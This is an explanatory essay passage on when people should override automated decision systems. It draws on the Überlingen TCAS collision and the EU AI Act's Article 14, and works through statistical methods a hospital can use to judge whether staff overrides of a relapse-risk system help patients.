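On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet were on course to collide above Überlingen in southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, a system that detects nearby aircraft and tells pilots to climb or descend. According to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by BFU, the German accident investigator, the air traffic controller in Zurich noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. TCAS then told them to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The report's timeline shows that one of the Tupolev's crew pointed out that TCAS said "climb", and another said that the controller was guiding them down. They kept descending, as did the Boeing's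 crew, who were following TCAS. The aircraft collided 36 seconds after TCAS told the Boeing's crew to descend, and all 71 people on board died.

The Tupolev's crew hadn't broken a clear rule. The BFU found that international and national regulations on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. Flight International reported that the Tupolev's flight manual, Russian regulations and the TCAS manufacturer's guidance all put the controller's instructions first.

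The controller didn't know what instructions TCAS had given either crew. Thirteen seconds before the collision, the Boeing's pilots told Zurich control that they were descending. TCAS gives two aircraft opposite instructions, which keeps them apart only if both crews obey. A pilot who overrides it therefore needs to be right about the other aircraft as well as his own, because its crew may be relying on him to climb.

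The current rule is in the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*. ACAS is the general name for systems like TCAS, and a resolution advisory is an instruction to climb, descend or otherwise avoid a collision. Pilots must follow the instruction immediately, even if it conflicts with the controller's, and must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. They should tell the controller as soon as they can. After that, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilots report that they are clear of the conflict.

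Pilots must follow the instruction unless "doing so would jeopardise the safety of the aircraft", for example by making it stall or hit the ground. The European regulator, EASA, warns that some crews have read their manuals as letting them disregard an instruction because of what they can see outside, and says that the rule applies in all weather. The UK CAA's *SERA.3201 General* still leaves the pilot-in-command responsible for taking whatever action will best avoid a collision.

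A clear rule doesn't guarantee that people will follow it. *TCAS Trouble* (Shieff, 2020) reports a finding by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, that crews flew only 38% of these instructions correctly over twelve months. In 34% of cases the aircraft moved in the wrong direction. IATA, the airlines' trade association, asks airlines to have pilots report such events, to analyse the reports and to give feedback. A ward should likewise check what staff do when they are rushed or working at night, because a rule that seemed workable in a meeting may fail in those conditions.

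TCAS detects the danger directly, and the other aircraft is relying on the pilot to obey. Neither is true of a relapse forecast, so the ward should not conclude that staff should always follow the system. The ward can still copy the way the rule works, by choosing the default in advance, keeping the exceptions narrow and telling other people what to do when someone uses one. If there is no time to work out a likelihood ratio, staff could take whichever option they can undo, warn anyone about to act on the system's advice and complete the record by the end of the shift. For cases where neither option can be undone, the hospital should use the record of past cases to decide beforehand whose judgement stands.

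### What the law asks for

The European Union's AI Act makes the power to override a legal requirement for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in medicine, hiring and policing. Article 14 says that providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

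- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults;
- stay aware of the danger of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or "disregard, override or reverse" its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it.

Article 14 also covers systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

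An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties. The starting date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring. For AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as many medical devices, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, criticises laws of this kind in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies and argues that they rely on people to catch an algorithm's mistakes without adding too many of their own, which the evidence suggests people mostly can't do. He thinks such policies can also do harm, because they make a flawed algorithm look safe and shift the blame for its errors onto the person overseeing it. Green wants agencies to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence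 that the proposed oversight works, then submit both to public review.

Green's criticism fits the bail judges, most of whom did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. It is a weaker argument against letting the nurse override, because she has information the system can't have. But a nurse who understands the system, knows about automation bias and has a working override button would satisfy Article 14 whether or not her overrides help patients. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that there is little evidence on when judges' overrides improve decisions. To answer Green, a hospital has to measure for itself whether its nurses' overrides help patients.

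### Counting right and wrong overrides

When there are two options and both mistakes are equally bad, overrides help if more than half of them are right. If *r* of *n* overrides are right, the net gain is 2*r* − *n* correct decisions.

Suppose 24 of the ward's first 40 overrides were right, a gain of eight correct decisions. That could be luck. If *p* is the share that were right, an approximate 95% interval for the long-run share is

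*p* ± 1.96 √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

Here that gives 60% plus or minus 15 points, or about 45% to 75%. Because the interval includes 50%, the hospital can't tell from this count whether overrides help. If 120 of 200 were right, the share would still be 60%, but the interval would be about 53% to 67%, and the hospital could be fairly confident that overrides help.

The number of cases a hospital needs depends on how good the overrides are. The table shows how many cases would give it about an 80% chance of an interval entirely above 50%.

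| Long-run share of overrides that are right | Overrides needed |
|---|---|
| 55% | About 780 |
| 60% | About 190 |
| 75% | About 30 |

If overrides based on new facts are right three-quarters of the time, a ward could therefore confirm within months that they are worth having. It might take years to find this out for a group of overrides that is right 55% of the time, but the ward would also gain less from knowing.

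When the mistakes aren't equally bad, the share of overrides that must be right is no longer half. On the ward, keeping a patient against the system's advice saves 6 units if he would have relapsed and wastes 1 if he wouldn't, so these overrides help if more than one in seven (14%) is right. Discharging a patient against advice saves 1 if he stays well and loses 6 if he relapses, so more than six in seven (86%) must be right. With a record of 24 right out of 40, the ward should allow the first kind of override and stop the second, because the whole interval around that rate would be far above 14% and well below 86%. The hospital will have to estimate outcomes for the patients it kept in, since it can't observe whether they would have relapsed after discharge.

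It should choose the number of cases in advance. If it looks at the results five times along the way and stops as soon as an interval excludes 50%, the chance of seeing an effect that doesn't exist rises from 5% to about 14%. Alsaidan and colleagues show a practical way to plan. They first reviewed a pilot sample of alerts and judged 54 of 92 overrides appropriate, or 59%. From this they worked out that they needed 307 for an interval from about 53% to 64%. (In the full sample, 79% turned out to be appropriate, which is a reminder that pilots can be some way off.)

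The hospital should count overrides separately for each ground and keep counting, because people adapt to rules. Suppose staff cite a new fact in 20 overrides in the first quarter, and 15 of those are right. A year later they cite one in 60 overrides, and 27 are right. Staff have probably learned to record hunches as new facts. The ward should then read some of the records and check whether the facts in them meet its tests.

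None of this shows whether the rule has improved care overall. It may have prevented bad overrides, but it may also have discouraged good ones, and there is no record of overrides that never happened. To find out, the hospital could introduce the rule on some wards before others, in random order, and compare outcomes for all patients across the wards.

Withholding the recommendation for some patients at random can also test the recommendation itself. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) analyses a recommendation much as a medical trial analyses a prescription that some patients don't take. The recommendation can affect the outcome only by changing what somebody does. In the paper's online experiment, each person made 25 hiring decisions with help from one of several algorithms. People did best with an algorithm designed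 on the assumption that it would sway them only when they were unsure. They outperformed both unaided people and the best algorithm working alone.

### Do people know anything the system doesn't?

A doctor's overrides may do harm overall even if she has noticed something real. If the hospital told her to stop overriding, it would lose that information, so the hospital needs a separate test for it.

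Suppose the hospital finds 100 pairs of past patients with identical inputs, so the system gave both patients in each pair the same score. In each pair, one patient relapsed and the other didn't. The doctor saw all of them and wrote down a risk for each before she looked at the score, and she gave the two patients in each pair different figures. If she knows nothing beyond the inputs, she will have given the higher risk to the patient who relapsed in about 50 pairs. If she did so in 62, the chance of doing at least that well by luck is about 1%, so she has probably noticed something that isn't in the inputs.

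*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur and colleagues, 2023) turns this idea into a general test. The test pairs cases with the same or very similar inputs, swaps the expert's two forecasts in randomly chosen pairs and recalculates her total error. It repeats this many times. If the expert has no information beyond the inputs, her real forecasts should do no better than the shuffled ones. If they beat nearly all of the shuffled versions, she must be using other information.

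Alur and colleagues applied the test to emergency doctors deciding whether to admit patients with bleeding in the stomach or gut. The doctors appeared to use information that a standard screening score lacked, although the score was arguably more accurate than they were. A doctor can add useful information but lose more accuracy by misreading the chart, much as the planner with the promotion did. The right response is to collect what the doctors know and combine it with the score, since letting them overrule it freely would bring back their mistakes.

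If the patients in a pair are only similar, the doctor may pass the test by picking up a recorded difference between them, such as a two-year age gap. With few pairs, she may fail even though she knows something. The test also requires her forecasts for ordinary patients, which is another reason to record some cases in which nobody overrides.

The hospital will also want to know which facts people are missing and what they are worth. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration*, measure this by imagining a perfect reasoner who sees only the decisions people made and does as well as possible with them. They then give the reasoner an extra fact about each case and see how much better it does. If *R* is the best average result the reasoner can get, the unused value of a fact *V*, given people's decisions *D*, is

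*R*(*V* and *D*) − *R*(*D*).

If people have already made full use of the fact, the difference is zero.

If the ward had sent home all 1,000 of the hospital's past patients with the same inputs, 50 would have relapsed, at a cost of 300 units. Knowing only which patients had no carer wouldn't have changed any decision, because their risk was 14%, just below the threshold. Knowing only who hadn't collected their medicine wouldn't have helped either, because that group's risk was 13%. But 20 patients had neither a carer nor their medicine, and eight of them would have relapsed. Keeping those 20 in hospital would have cost 12 units instead of 48, so knowing both facts would have saved 36 units.

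A hospital that tested one fact at a time would discard both. Guo and colleagues instead use the Shapley value, which averages what a fact adds over every combination of the others. Here, that average is 18 units for each fact. Chance can distort the result when a combination is rare. Twenty patients is a very small sample, so the hospital should check the result on other patients before relying on it.

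Guo and colleagues tried the method on an experiment in which people judged whether videos were deepfakes, first alone and then with an AI's prediction. Of seven video features, people left the most value unused in a flickering face, which the AI used better than any other feature. Seeing the AI's prediction helped people use this feature, but they still left much more of its value unused than the AI did. A similar analysis of the ward's decisions might show that the staff should ask about carers more often, or that the developers should add carers to the model, in which case the nurse's news would no longer be a reason to override it.

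### Giving some people more discretion

Few people build up a long enough record for an override rule to depend on how often each person has been right. Such a rule would let a doctor whose overrides are usually right override freely and make everyone else ask for permission. *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* (2014) counted warnings about drugs and kidney function over three years. Of the 584 prescribers who received any, 93% had 20 or fewer.

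Short records also make people look more different than they are. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, reviewers checked eight overrides by each of 62 prescribers. They judged 32% of the overrides inappropriate, and 37 prescribers had at least three inappropriate ones. If every prescriber had the same 32% rate, about 31 of them would have had three or more by chance.

A hospital can allow for this by pulling each person's record towards the average. Suppose 45% of all overrides at the hospital are right. It could treat every doctor as if she had started with 40 overrides at that rate, 18 of them right, and add her own. A doctor with 12 right out of 20 would have an estimated rate of 30 out of 60, or 50%. One with 120 out of 200 would have 138 out of 240, or 57.5%. The more the doctors really differ in skill, the smaller the imaginary starting record should be. Forty is about right if their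 long-run rates typically lie within about eight points of the average.

Even a good estimate can be unfair. A consultant who takes the most difficult patients may be wrong more often than a less skilled colleague. Someone who works part-time will take years to earn discretion that a full-time colleague gets quickly, and someone the hospital doesn't allow to override can't build a record of overrides at all. Patients have a complaint too, since two people with the same risk and the same news from home could get different decisions depending on who was on duty.

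The hospital can avoid some of this by letting everyone record a forecast, including people whose forecasts don't decide anything, and scoring those forecasts. It can compare doctors only on similar patients. It can also base discretion mainly on the reason for the override. A nurse in her first week who has rung the carer could then hold the patient overnight, while a consultant with thirty years' experience who has only reread the chart would have to find a second reader.
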